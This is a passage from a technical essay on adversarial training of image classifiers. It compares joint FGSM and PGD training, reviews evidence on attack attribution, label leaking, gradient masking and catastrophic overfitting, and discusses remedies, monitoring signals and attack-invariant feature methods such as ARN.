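| Automated search | 21% | 37% |
| By hand | 26% | 88% |

On the successful automated examples at 0.3, an undefended network agreed with the human label 33% of the time, and a network trained on PGD examples at the same limit never did. The sample is small, but Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, found the same pattern with hand-made images. PGD training raised their network's accuracy on PGD examples from 0.0% to 88.9% and lowered its accuracy on invariance-based examples from 80.0% to 57.9%. When they trained on both kinds together, accuracy was 79.0% on the PGD examples and 71.0% on the invariance-based ones. That mixture worked because people had supplied new labels for the altered digits. FGSM examples keep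 the original label, so adding them to PGD training doesn't give the network that correction.

Even a mathematical guarantee of robustness doesn't help here. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network proven to keep at least 87% accuracy on MNIST under any l-infinity change up to 0.4. On their automated examples at that limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but matched the human label only 63% of the time. On the hand-made examples, it matched the human label 12% of the time.

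Individual FGSM and PGD examples may still show the original digit, so these results do not refute the premise outright. But the training objective penalises any change in the network's prediction inside the perturbation set, including at points where the true class has changed. A network can meet that objective with features that have little to do with the class. One example, from Tramèr and colleagues, is the number of pixels brighter than one half. This should generally be a very poor guide to whether a digit is an 8, but in MNIST it happens to be a fairly good one, and l-infinity noise of 0.4 does not affect it. Such a feature would withstand FGSM and PGD without being a stable feature of the class.

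The unwanted invariance also extends to larger perturbations than the robustness does. Robustness drops sharply past the training limit, but networks trained on PGD examples with a limit of 0.2 did worse than undefended ones on invariance-based examples at 0.3 and above.

### How different FGSM and PGD really are

A detector can often identify which attack altered an image. In *Attribution of Gradient Based Adversarial Attacks for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions*, Goebel, Bunk and colleagues (2021) ran FGSM and PGD on ImageNet photographs against the standard classifiers VGG16 and ResNet50, then trained another network to identify the attack. Its mean average precision (maximum 1) in distinguishing unaltered, FGSM and PGD images was between 0.919 and 0.978, depending on how they prepared the images.

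Their best detector used counts of which pixel values occur side by side. It was much better at identifying the attack than at identifying the network under attack. For the weakest FGSM images made against VGG16, it misidentified the target as ResNet50 about three quarters of the time, but misclassified only about one in a thousand as PGD.

The difference in perturbation size may explain much of this. Their FGSM changed each pixel value by one to three colour levels. Their PGD took 8 to 16 steps of one to three levels each, so it could change a value much more. They do not report a common limit for the two attacks. One version of the detector made more errors when the sizes were closer. It mistook 8.7% of VGG16's three-level FGSM images for PGD with eight one-level steps, compared with 0.9% of the one-level FGSM images.

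*Adversarial Attack Attribution* (Dotter, Xie and colleagues, 2021) found distinguishable traces on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, but it compared FGSM with DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack, not PGD. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner both try to keep the change to the image as small as possible, so the size of the change could again be part of the trace. For CIFAR-10, with FGSM and DeepFool in l-infinity, the classifier named the right attack for 50% to 58% of images, where guessing would give 33%.

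All of these images came from attacks on undefended networks, but the argument depends on FGSM and PGD differing at the same limit on the network being trained. How much they differ depends on how much the loss curves inside the perturbation set. As in the earlier examples with a single input value, the two attacks reach different points when the loss rises and then falls within the limit, and the same point when the loss is a straight line. So wherever training has made the loss nearly straight, a second attack adds almost nothing.

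A simple check would be to record, during joint training, the share of pixel values that FGSM and PGD shift in the same direction. At 50% the two perturbations would be no more alike than random ones, and near 100% joint training would amount to training on the same example twice.

### One network with two rules

If the traces do differ, a network can use them to recognise the attack and learn a separate rule for each one, which is a problem for the next step of the argument.

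Suppose a network adds two internal features, a and b, to get its score. The label y is +1 or −1, and the margin is the label times the score, so a positive margin means a correct answer. The features (a, b) are (2y, 0) on FGSM examples and (0, 2y) on PGD examples. The margin is 2 in both cases, so the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−margin)), is 0.127 for both attacks. The average and maximum of the two losses are therefore also 0.127.

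This network classifies everything correctly, but neither feature is useful under both attacks. Feature a is zero on PGD examples and b is zero on FGSM examples, so the features reveal which attack produced the input. A third attack might set both to zero, leaving the network with no information about the label. A different network with a single feature, equal to 2y under both attacks, has the same training loss.

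Large networks have room for two rules, but whether they learn both in joint training is an empirical question, and the simpler single rule may often win. There is good evidence, though, that networks use whatever predicts the label, including signals that people cannot see. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) slightly perturbed CIFAR-10 images so that a network classified each one as another class, then relabelled the images to match. In one version, the true class determined the wrong label, so every dog might be labelled "cat". A new network trained on these images classified 43.7% of the ordinary test images correctly, although everything visible in the training images pointed to the wrong answer. The figure was 63.3% with randomly chosen wrong labels and 95.3% with ordinary training.

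A network can evidently extract class information from the perturbation itself, so it may not learn to ignore the perturbation as a nuisance. FGSM examples can offer an even easier shortcut, label leaking, in which the perturbation reveals the correct label.

The premise also assumes that class content and attackable detail are separate. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many easily attacked features respond to small, predictive parts of what people see, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. Zhang and colleagues also list whiskers among the invariant features of cats. If both are right, whiskers can help a person recognise a cat and also be easy for an attacker to alter.

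### What two similar attacks can rule out

Training on an attack discourages the network from using features that the attack can disrupt. Adding a second attack helps only if it disrupts features that the first does not. When FGSM and PGD share a perturbation set, training on either one discourages much the same features, and many very different networks can resist both attacks.

Two small linear models illustrate this. Each input has 11 coordinates, all equal to 0.25 times the label, so they all carry the same information. Model A has a weight of 4 on the first coordinate and 0 on the rest. Model B has a weight of 0 on the first coordinate and 0.4 on each of the other ten. On clean inputs, both models have a margin of 1 (4 × 0.25 for A and 10 × 0.4 × 0.25 for B).

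For a linear model with weights w and clean margin m, the lowest margin that an attacker with limit ε can reach is

$$m-\varepsilon\|w\|_1\ \text{ under l-infinity}\qquad\qquad m-\varepsilon\|w\|_2\ \text{ under l2}$$

The l1 norm of the weights is 4 for both models. The l2 norm is 4 for A but 0.4 × √10 ≈ 1.26 for B.

| Attack | Margin of A | Margin of B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| FGSM, l-infinity limit 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
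| PGD, l-infinity limit 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Strongest l2 attack of size 0.5 | −1 | about 0.37 |
| Last ten coordinates set to zero | 1 | 0 |

FGSM and PGD produce the same example for each model because the gradient's signs are the same at every point, so every PGD step moves toward the corner that FGSM reaches in one step. If PGD starts at a random point, the two examples can differ only in coordinates that don't affect the model's output.

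Joint training does not favor model A or model B, because both have a logistic loss of 0.313 on clean inputs and 0.437 on FGSM and PGD examples. Their losses therefore remain equal whether training averages the two attack losses, takes the larger one, alternates between attacks or adds clean images. A more thorough search for adversarial examples would not separate the models either, because FGSM and PGD already reach the lowest margin in the l-infinity set, which is 0.6 for both.

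The l2 attack does distinguish A from B. For an input with label +1, the attacker against A uses the whole 0.5 to move the first coordinate from 0.25 to −0.25, its value in the other class, though the other ten coordinates still indicate the correct class. Against B, the attacker must spread the change over ten coordinates, which lowers each by only about 0.16.

This doesn't make B better in general, because each model is robust to some changes outside the training set and not to others. If something erases the last ten coordinates, as a patch over part of a picture might, B loses all the information it uses and A is unaffected.

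In practice, something other than the attacks would determine whether training produced A or B. Weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of squared weights, would favour B, because its sum is 1.6 and A's is 16. A developer who then found that B withstood l2 attacks might attribute this to joint training when it was an effect of weight decay.

Real networks are not linear, and FGSM and PGD can find different weaknesses in them. But the example shows that even perfect knowledge of a network's behaviour on one perturbation set is not enough to predict its behaviour on others. The example is consistent with the more modest claim about unseen attack algorithms in the same set, since both models withstand every l-infinity attack up to 0.1. They withstand these attacks because they have a good margin at the worst point of the set, which training on PGD alone would also have produced.

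Zhou and colleagues concede much of this, warning that features learned from a few attacks may fail against perturbations that look very different. They contrast PGD and AutoAttack, whose perturbations look alike, with an attack that warps the image. Zhang and colleagues support the premise by comparing attacks to domains, such as photographs and sketches of the same objects. A network can learn features from such domains that carry over to new ones. They acknowledge that the link between attacks and domains has no rigorous proof. The comparison is also weaker for FGSM and PGD, because it works best when the training domains vary in many ways and these two attacks vary in very few.

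### Invariance to an attack and invariance across attacks

The phrase "attack-invariant" can mean that a feature is the same on clean and attacked inputs, or that it is the same whichever attack changed the input. If h(x) is the list of the network's internal features, and x_F and x_P are the FGSM and PGD versions of an image x, then

$$\|h(x_F)-h(x_P)\|\ \le\ \|h(x_F)-h(x)\|+\|h(x_P)-h(x)\|$$

If both attacks leave the features close to their clean values, the features must also be similar across the attacks, but the converse doesn't hold. For example, an undefended network might give a score of 1 to a clean image and −1 to both attacked versions. The score is the same under FGSM and PGD, so nobody could tell from it which attack was used, but the answer is wrong both times. A feature that is always zero is invariant both across attacks and between clean and attacked images, but it is useless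 for classifying them.

Plain joint training enforces neither kind of invariance. It rewards correct answers, and in the example with features a and b, the answers are correct even though the features differ completely. Models A and B, by contrast, each have identical scores under FGSM and PGD, so a penalty on the difference between those scores would be zero for both and could not help the developer choose between them. Neither could a penalty on the gap between clean and attacked scores, since that gap is 0.4 for each model.

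### Robustness depends on the perturbation set

Ilyas and colleagues gave the idea of a stable feature a precise definition. For them a feature is any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels of +1 and −1, they call a feature useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if it still does so after the worst allowed change. Here ρ and γ are positive numbers, and Δ(x) is the perturbation set around x:

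$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho \qquad\qquad \text{robust: } \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma$$

A useful feature that fails the second test for every γ ≥ 0 is non-robust. It helps the network classify ordinary images, but an attacker can alter an image so that the feature favors the wrong class.

These definitions take the infimum, or lowest value, over the entire set of allowed changes, and they include no attack algorithm. FGSM and PGD with the same norm and limit therefore share one class of robust features, rather than defining two classes whose overlap might be more reliable. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) describes robust features as "invariant to attack", a convenient shorthand that leaves out the set.

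The scores of models A and B are features in this sense, because they have mean 0 and variance 1 on clean inputs when the labels are equally common. Both scores have a usefulness of 1, which falls to 0.6 under l-infinity changes of 0.1. Under l2 changes of 0.5, it falls to about 0.37 for B and −1 for A. A's score is therefore a robust feature under the l-infinity changes but a non-robust feature under the l2 changes.

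Under this definition, invariance between clean and attacked inputs gives a lower bound on robust usefulness. If no allowed change moves a ρ-useful feature by more than τ, its robust usefulness is at least ρ − τ. Invariance across two attacks gives no such bound, because both attacks may move the feature equally far from its clean value.

Wang and Horne (2020), in *Understanding (Non-)Robust Feature Disentanglement and the Relationship Between Low- and High-Dimensional Adversarial Attacks*, tested how far such features carry over. They used a CIFAR-10 training set that Ilyas and colleagues had built to contain mainly the features of an adversarially trained network. Networks trained on this set without attacks gained robustness to PGD in both l2 and l-infinity, though not at the stronger l-infinity limit of 8/255. When the attacker could rotate the image by up to 30 degrees, however, a ResNet-50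 trained on the robust set had 24.94% accuracy, compared with 36.77% for one trained on the original images.

Some of that drop reflects the second network's lower accuracy in general. On unaltered images, the first network scored 94.84% and the second 84.75%. But under rotation, the first kept about 39% of that accuracy and the second only 29%. Features that withstand PGD did not help against rotation here, and they may have hurt.

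### Adversarial examples that use no features of the data

All four premises assume that a network's vulnerability depends on which features it uses. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* that this explains only some adversarial examples, those that manipulate predictive but fragile patterns in the data. Others, which they call adversarial bugs, exploit blind spots specific to one set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for causes other than non-robust features but did not measure how common those causes were.

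To distinguish adversarial examples that manipulate features of the data from those that are bugs, Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of each network from different random starting weights. The copies should learn similar features but have different weaknesses. If an adversarial example against the original network also changes the copies' average output, it probably manipulates features. If their output hardly changes, the example is probably a bug. They measured the distance between the copies' outputs for the clean and attacked image, divided by the typical distance between clean images of the two classes. A value near 0 indicates a bug, and a value near 1 indicates that the copies assign the attacked image to a different class.

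For an adversarially trained ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, 36.6% of successful attacks scored below 0.10 at a perturbation limit of 8/255, but only 3.5% did at 32/255. The standard network showed the same shift at much smaller limits, from 64.3% at 1/255 to 0.2% at 8/255. These shares depend on the cut-off, and Crawford and colleagues expect bugs and feature-based examples to lie on a continuum. Still, at 8/255, the limit most often used for CIFAR-10, a sizeable share of the attacks that succeed despite adversarial training may have little to do with the choice of features.

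This also makes a gain in robust accuracy harder to interpret. Crawford and colleagues tested sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that perturbs the network's weights and uses no adversarial images. It raised accuracy under PGD at 1/255 from 66.5% to 79.1%, and bugs became much rarer. But the features were no harder to manipulate. An attacker needed an average l-infinity change of 0.013 with or without the method, compared with 0.051 for the adversarially trained network. If joint training improves accuracy against an unseen attack, the reason could likewise be fewer bugs rather than attack-invariant features. Repeating the copies test on a jointly trained network and a PGD-only one would help distinguish the two explanations. Crawford and colleagues generated their examples with 100-step PGD, so their results don't show whether FGSM finds a different share of bugs.

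## What the one-step examples can do to training

At the same limit, FGSM examples may add little to PGD examples, and they can do harm because a network can learn to classify them correctly without becoming robust to anything else. Researchers describe this problem with three overlapping terms: label leaking, gradient masking and catastrophic overfitting. Most of the evidence comes from networks trained on FGSM examples alone, so it applies to joint training only if the PGD examples fail to counteract the problem.

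### Label leaking

FGSM uses the correct label to compute the gradient, so the perturbation can give that label away. For a linear classifier with weights w and labels y of +1 or −1, the perturbation is

$$\delta=-\varepsilon\,y\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$$

The perturbation δ can take only two values, one for each class, whatever the image shows, so someone who knew w could read the label from δ alone. The linear classifier can't use this information, but a network with more layers could learn to detect sign(w) and predict −1 whenever it appears.

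In a deep network the gradient differs from image to image, which makes the pattern less obvious. Even so, Kurakin and colleagues found in 2016 that networks trained this way on ImageNet could be more accurate on FGSM examples than on clean images. They reasoned that a single step using the true label changes the image so predictably that the network learns to recognise the change. They solved the problem by leaving the true label out of the attack, for example by stepping towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability.

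PGD is harder to exploit in this way. If the network classifies the FGSM point correctly because it detects the pattern, the loss there is low, and PGD's later steps move away from it. In joint training, a network could still infer the label from the FGSM examples and use a different rule for the PGD examples, as in the two-rule network described earlier. Running FGSM with the network's predicted label instead of the true one would remove the advantage of doing this, because the perturbation would then encode only the prediction.

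### Gradient masking

A network can also learn to resist FGSM by curving the loss around each image so that the gradient at the clean image points to a harmless corner of the perturbation set. FGSM then steps past the damaging points, as in the earlier example with a single input value.

FGSM training does not discourage this, because it lowers the loss only at the point FGSM returns. If the loss bends, later FGSM examples become easier and the measured loss falls, even though the loss may still be high elsewhere in the set. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (Li, Jana and colleagues, 2020) reports that *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2018) traced the failure of FGSM training to gradient masking.

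Training on FGSM examples can leave a network vulnerable to PGD. In an early experiment, Li, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Learning More Robust Features with Adversarial Training*, trained an MNIST network on clean images and FGSM examples with a limit of 0.2 per pixel. The network classified 94.92% of FGSM examples correctly, but only 6.12% of examples from a PGD attack with 20 steps of 0.01. Starting from the clean image, that attack can change each pixel by at most 0.2, so its examples were within the limit used in training.

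Their CIFAR-10 network scored 85.26% under FGSM and 10.43% under PGD, but these scores are harder to compare because PGD may have searched a larger set of perturbations. FGSM changed each value by 4 colour levels, while PGD took 12 steps of one level with no stated limit on the total change.

They also measured how far PGD moved the networks' internal features. FGSM training made the features somewhat more stable but still not very robust. High accuracy on FGSM examples is therefore poor evidence that a network has learned stable features, let alone attack-invariant ones.

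Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues' 2018 paper addresses this problem with ensemble adversarial training, which generates some of the one-step examples on other networks with fixed weights. Changes to the loss surface of the network being trained can't weaken those examples. But such transfer attacks often don't find the perturbations that raise that network's loss the most.

### Catastrophic overfitting

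Catastrophic overfitting is a sudden failure. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) introduced the name in *Fast is better than free* after seeing FGSM-trained networks overfit to FGSM examples within a couple of epochs (passes through the data).

The timing of the collapse varies between experiments. When Wang, Song and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in *Multi-stage Optimization based Adversarial Training* (2021), accuracy under 7-step PGD fell almost to zero after epoch 19. In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), the collapse came around epoch 13. Accuracy under 10-step PGD dropped on the test images, while accuracy under FGSM jumped on both training and test images. The rise on test images distinguishes this from ordinary overfitting, because the network had specialised in the attack rather than in the training images. The same paper found a similar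 collapse with a one-step l-infinity version of DeepFool, so the problem is not limited to FGSM.

The problem still appears in recent work. In *Avoiding catastrophic overfitting in fast adversarial training with adaptive similarity step size*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2025) report a collapse after 20 epochs of plain FGSM training on a ResNet18.

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that a collapsed network has lost almost all the features it had learned to share between classes. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes a network give a particular answer. They report divided pathways inside the network and universal patterns that distinguish the classes. If they are right, a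 collapsed network has learned roughly the kind of attack-specific rule that joint training should prevent.

### Two transformers with different outcomes

Catastrophic overfitting also affects large modern networks. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, trained a Swin transformer, a widely used type of image network, on ImageNet for 100 epochs using FGSM with a random start. The network collapsed after epoch 43, and at epoch 57 its accuracy was 52% on FGSM examples but 9.78% under 100-step PGD.

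Zhao and Bagchi (2025), in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, got a very different result with the same kind of network. They fine-tuned a pretrained Swin on five smaller datasets, using either FGSM or 7-step PGD, and training did not collapse at a limit of 4/255 or 8/255. Robust accuracy with FGSM was on average 0.39 percentage points lower than with PGD at 4/255, and 1.39 points lower at 8/255. At 4/255, training with FGSM took about a quarter of the time.

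Those averages use each run's peak accuracy under 10-step PGD, so they could miss a failure late in training or gradient masking that makes PGD ineffective too. But Zhao and Bagchi also ran AutoAttack on 1,000 test images from each of two datasets, and the average differences between FGSM and PGD training were at most 0.5 points.

FGSM training can collapse even with pretraining and a small limit. The Swin that collapsed started from pretrained weights, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested it at 4/255.

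| | Swin that collapsed | Swin that stayed stable |
|---|---|---|
| Study | Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues | Zhao and Bagchi |
| Starting weights | ordinary pretraining | adversarial pretraining |
| Training data | ImageNet | five smaller datasets |
| FGSM starting point | random | clean image |
| Limit | 4/255 in the tests | 4/255 and 8/255 |

The kind of pretraining probably matters because of how much the loss curves. Suppose that along the direction of attack the loss has slope g and curvature c. A step of length ε changes it by about

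$$g\varepsilon+\tfrac12c\varepsilon^2$$

FGSM uses the first term and ignores the second. The ratio of the second to the first is cε/2g, so FGSM's approximation is better when the limit or c/g is smaller. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured a version of that ratio on ImageNet. It averaged roughly 10,000 for an ordinary Swin and 2.17 for one trained with 3-step PGD. The values varied widely between images, but an adversarially pretrained network starts with a much straighter loss, where FGSM and PGD produce similar examples.

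Zhao and Bagchi's results also suggest that the limit matters. The perturbations from FGSM and PGD became less alike as the limit grew. When Zhao and Bagchi fine-tuned all the weights on Caltech256, a set of object photographs, PGD's advantage in robustness was 0.9 points at 4/255, 0.3 at 8/255 and 3.2 at 12/255. At 16/255, FGSM training led to catastrophic overfitting and the difference reached 10 points.

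Training only the final layer, with all earlier features fixed, avoided collapse even at a perturbation size of 32/255. The network then had little freedom to make its loss surface more curved. The FGSM version was still 5.9 points less robust than the PGD version because FGSM was the weaker attack.

Training length is another possible explanation. Forty-three epochs of ImageNet amount to about 55 million images, whereas Zhao and Bagchi's 40 epochs on Caltech256 come to at most 1.2 million, so their runs may have ended before a collapse could develop. But Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network collapsed after slightly under a million images, so a short run does not by itself prevent collapse. The architectures also differ, so none of these comparisons isolates the effect of adversarial pretraining.

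FGSM can be good enough outside image classification too. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues fine-tuned networks that predict the result of an action, and found that FGSM improved planning about as much as PGD (*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, 2025). They measured planning success rather than accuracy under attack, so their result is weak evidence about catastrophic overfitting in classifiers.

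### Remedies for FGSM training

The simplest remedy is a random start. Wong, Rice and Kolter move the image to a random point in the perturbation set, take one step of 1.25 times the perturbation limit, and clip the result back to the set. This varies the training examples but also makes them weaker.

When FGSM has a random start, a limit of 8 levels and a step of 8, a pixel that is initially shifted in the direction of the step ends at the full 8. A pixel initially shifted the other way ends between 0 and 8, or 4 on average, so the overall average is 6. Zhao, Ding and colleagues measured an average of 6 for this step size and 6.875 for a step of 10. Against an adversarially trained ResNet18, plain FGSM succeeded 48.48% of the time, compared with 42.36% and 45.10% for the two random-start versions.

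A random start also tends to postpone the collapse rather than prevent it. Li, Jana and colleagues trained networks this way on CIFAR-10 with 25 random seeds, and every run collapsed by epoch 70 of a planned 100. Under a shorter schedule, they measured accuracy every 10 batches and found that even a run that seemed successful had collapsed briefly, then recovered within a few batches. The usual measurement at the end of each epoch had missed this.

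N-FGSM adds more noise. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma, Durand and colleagues, 2024) describes the attack as typically starting up to twice the limit away from the clean image, taking a step equal to the limit, and not cutting the result back. At a limit of 8/255, the total change can reach 24/255. N-FGSM retains some robustness at larger limits, where the ordinary random start fails, but Zhao, Ding and colleagues say that the large changes reduce clean accuracy. Such changes also complicate tests at larger limits, because the network has already trained on some changes beyond the nominal 8/255.

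GradAlign, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed in 2020, tackles the bent loss directly. It adds a penalty when the gradient at the clean image and the gradient at a random nearby point have different directions:

$$1-\cos\big(\nabla_xL(x),\ \nabla_xL(x+\eta)\big)$$

Here η is uniform noise within the limit. The penalty is zero when the gradients point in the same direction and two when they are opposite. Computing the penalty requires extra gradient computations. In the fine-tuning experiments of Zhao and Bagchi at 8/255, it increased training time by 51% without improving average robustness over plain FGSM, probably because there was no collapse to prevent.

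Another option is to learn the starting point of the one-step attack. In *Boosting Fast Adversarial Training with Learnable Adversarial Initialization* (2021), this gave 52.81% test accuracy under 10-step PGD, compared with 53.33% for PGD training and 48.17% for FGSM training with gradient alignment. It took a third as long as PGD training.

A remedy from 2025 treats catastrophic overfitting as partly a label-leaking problem. The trainer runs FGSM for each class on a plain grey image, which reveals the pattern the network associates with that class. Before attacking a real image, the trainer randomly adds or subtracts the pattern for the image's correct label, so that the final perturbation reveals less about the label. The method also penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images, so its results can't be credited to the new starting point alone.

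Zhao, Zhang and colleagues repair collapsed networks with methods from research on backdoors, such as resetting or fine-tuning part of the network. They also adopt a constraint from that research that keeps individual weights from growing unusually large. De Palma and colleagues show that certified training, which calculates bounds on the network's output over the entire perturbation set, can also prevent collapse when tuned for that purpose.

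A network can even become robust without training on adversarial examples. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin on clean ImageNet images with a penalty on the size of the loss gradient. Its accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 was 51.58%, compared with 56.12% after training with 3-step PGD. The network saw no attacks during training, so it cannot have become robust by comparing them. A smooth loss near each image was apparently enough to produce most of the robustness that PGD training gives.

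### Whether PGD examples prevent the collapse

PGD examples are likely to help because PGD recomputes the gradient inside the perturbation set, so it can often find the high-loss region that FGSM steps over. The loss there enters the weight update, which penalizes bending the loss surface. De Palma and colleagues note that training with multi-step attacks produces networks whose loss is closer to linear.

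The weight on the PGD loss should matter, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a collapsed network has a loss of 0.1 on FGSM examples and 5.0 on PGD examples, while a sound network has losses of 1.2 and 1.5. If PGD has weight w and FGSM has weight 1 − w, the collapsed network has the lower total loss when

$$0.1(1-w)+5.0w\;<\;1.2(1-w)+1.5w$$

which holds for w below about 0.24. At equal weights, the sound network wins easily, with 1.35 against 2.55. A recipe that gives PGD only a tenth of the weight would favour collapse. So would a schedule that starts with FGSM alone and slowly adds PGD, though the later PGD training could repair the damage. The threshold would be different for real networks, and a lower total loss doesn't guarantee that training will find that solution.

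In Wang and colleagues' experiments, FGSM training collapsed, but training with two, four or eight PGD steps remained stable throughout. They then built a method that cycles through one epoch of clean images, one of random-start FGSM examples and one of PGD examples. With two PGD steps, it takes about as much compute as FGSM training, and they report that it avoids the collapse and outperforms both single-step and multi-step training that use similar compute. A full epoch of FGSM examples is apparently not too long if PGD examples follow. However, the clean epochs use mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, so the improvement may not come only from combining the attacks.

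Recovery experiments by Li, Jana and colleagues show the effect of PGD more directly. They trained a network with plain FGSM, without a random start, and switched to PGD for a few batches whenever PGD accuracy on validation images dropped sharply. The network collapsed several times but always recovered. A network trained with random-start FGSM and no PGD collapsed permanently after about 15,000 batches, or roughly 38 epochs.

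Their final method brings back the random start, which makes collapses rarer, and works as follows.

1. The trainer uses random-start FGSM and checks PGD accuracy on a validation batch every 20 batches.
2. If that accuracy has fallen by more than 10 points since the last check, the trainer uses 10-step PGD for the next 20 batches.
3. Training returns to FGSM once the accuracy has recovered.

Li, Jana and colleagues also used this method as a warm-up for ordinary PGD training. They report that the combination gave better robustness than PGD training alone and took much less time.

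*Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021) also uses PGD examples to prevent the collapse. But it adds a term that encourages similar internal features for FGSM and PGD examples, so its success is not evidence about plain joint training.

Zhao and Bagchi trained the final layer of a network with one attack, then fine-tuned the whole network with the other, using Stanford Dogs, a dataset of dog breeds. FGSM followed by PGD gave 65.73% accuracy under 10-step PGD at 4/255, compared with 64.64% when they used PGD both times. At 8/255, the figures were 37.35% and 36.56%. The mixed sequence took 465 minutes, compared with about 749 for PGD both times. The accuracy differences are small and come from one dataset, but the results suggest that an FGSM stage can save time without reducing robustness.

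Nearly all this work starts with FGSM training, which takes little compute, and adds PGD to keep it stable, rather than starting with PGD training and adding FGSM to make the network more general. The evidence supports using PGD to stabilize FGSM training, but gives little reason to think that FGSM examples improve a network that PGD training already keeps stable.

The effect of the mixing weight is also unclear. Wang, Li and their colleagues varied when PGD examples appeared or how many steps they took, not their share of a combined loss. A direct test would train networks with PGD weights such as 0, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, using several random seeds for each, and count how many collapse. Published results of that kind are hard to find. Equal weights would probably prevent most collapses, but there is no established minimum safe PGD weight.

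### Signs to monitor during training

Developers should record accuracy separately for each attack, because an average can hide a collapse on one of them. If FGSM accuracy rises from 56% to 90% while PGD accuracy falls from 46% to 20%, the average rises from 51% to 55%. Wong, Rice and Kolter found that testing on a single batch of 5-step PGD examples at the end of each epoch can be enough to detect the problem and stop training. This takes little compute, but more frequent checks are needed to catch brief collapses like those Li, Jana and colleagues saw. PGD accuracy can also be misleading if the network has learned to mask its gradients, so a final evaluation needs attacks designed for the particular defence.

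FGSM accuracy above clean accuracy is itself a warning that the attack has failed, since leaving the image unchanged would have fooled the network more often. The likely causes are label leaking and a curved loss surface, and rerunning FGSM without the true label would help distinguish them. If the accuracy gain disappears, the network was probably using the perturbation to identify the label.

A third check compares gradients at nearby points, using the same cosine as GradAlign but without adding it to the loss. A value near 1 means that the gradient at the clean image points in almost the same direction as the gradients nearby. A sudden fall suggests that the loss has begun to curve, even if accuracy hasn't changed much yet. Comparing the network's output scores on FGSM and PGD versions of an image can also help, since *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* found that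 the two sets of scores become very different when FGSM training collapses.

Anyone comparing joint training with PGD-only training needs these records for both. If the final weights are saved during a brief collapse, joint training could look much worse than it usually is. Choosing the best weights from each run would avoid that, but would hide how often the method fails.

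## Methods that enforce invariance across attacks

The two-rule network described earlier, which uses one feature on FGSM examples and another on PGD examples, has the same joint-training loss as a network with a single shared feature. A developer who wants the shared feature has to change training so that the two-rule network scores worse. Researchers have tried removing from the features any information that identifies the attack, evening out the losses across attacks, and testing each update on an attack that wasn't used to compute it.

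Each of these methods changes the loss, and some also change the architecture, so good results from them are not evidence for plain joint training. Their main experiments also don't train on FGSM and PGD examples together.

### Hiding the attack's identity

Zhou and colleagues leave the classifier unchanged and put a second network, the adversarial noise removing network (ARN), in front of it to clean up the image. The ARN's encoder turns the image into features, and its decoder reconstructs the image from them. Another network, the attack discriminator, is trained to predict from the features which attack produced the example, while the encoder is trained to make that prediction impossible.

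Suppose there are K training attacks, and let qₖ(j) be the probability that the discriminator gives to attack j when the example came from attack k. The discriminator minimises the first of these losses and the encoder the second:

$$L_{\text{disc}}=-\frac1K\sum_k \ln q_k(k)\qquad\qquad L_{\text{att}}=-\frac1K\sum_k\frac1K\sum_j\ln q_k(j)$$

L_att is lowest when the discriminator assigns every attack the same probability. With two attacks, that minimum is ln 2, about 0.69. If the discriminator assigns 90% probability to the correct attack, L_att rises to 1.20, so the encoder can lower the loss by removing the information that identified the attack.

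Features that are always zero would also defeat the discriminator, but the decoder couldn't redraw anything from them. The encoder's full loss therefore includes reconstruction:

$$L_E=L_{\text{mse}}+\lambda_1L_{\text{att}}+\lambda_2L_{\text{nor}}$$

L_mse is the squared distance between the restored image and the clean original. L_nor measures how far the distribution of each attack's features is from a standard Gaussian. Minimizing it pulls the features of every attack towards that same distribution, which Zhou and colleagues hope will help with attacks quite unlike those used in training.

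1. The trainer takes a batch of clean images and their attacked versions. The algorithm treats the attacked versions as given and does not regenerate them as the networks change.
2. The encoder computes features for the attacked images, and the discriminator guesses the attacks.
3. The decoder restores the images. A separate image discriminator judges whether they look like real ones.
4. The trainer updates the encoder and decoder, then both discriminators.

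These losses don't use class labels. ARN keeps class information only because reconstructing the image requires it, and the pixel error gives a cat's whiskers no more weight than the same number of carpet pixels. Zhou and colleagues list feedback from the classifier as future work.

The number of training attacks matters because with only one, the discriminator is always right and L_att is zero whatever the encoder does. A figure caption in the paper names untargeted PGD as the only training attack, but the description of the experiments and the ablation make clear that there were two. One version of ARN trained on untargeted PGD and targeted PGD, which steers the image towards a chosen wrong class. Another trained on untargeted PGD and DDN, an attack that looks for a small change in l2. The two PGD attacks provide little variety, since both run the same search over the same set with different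 goals.

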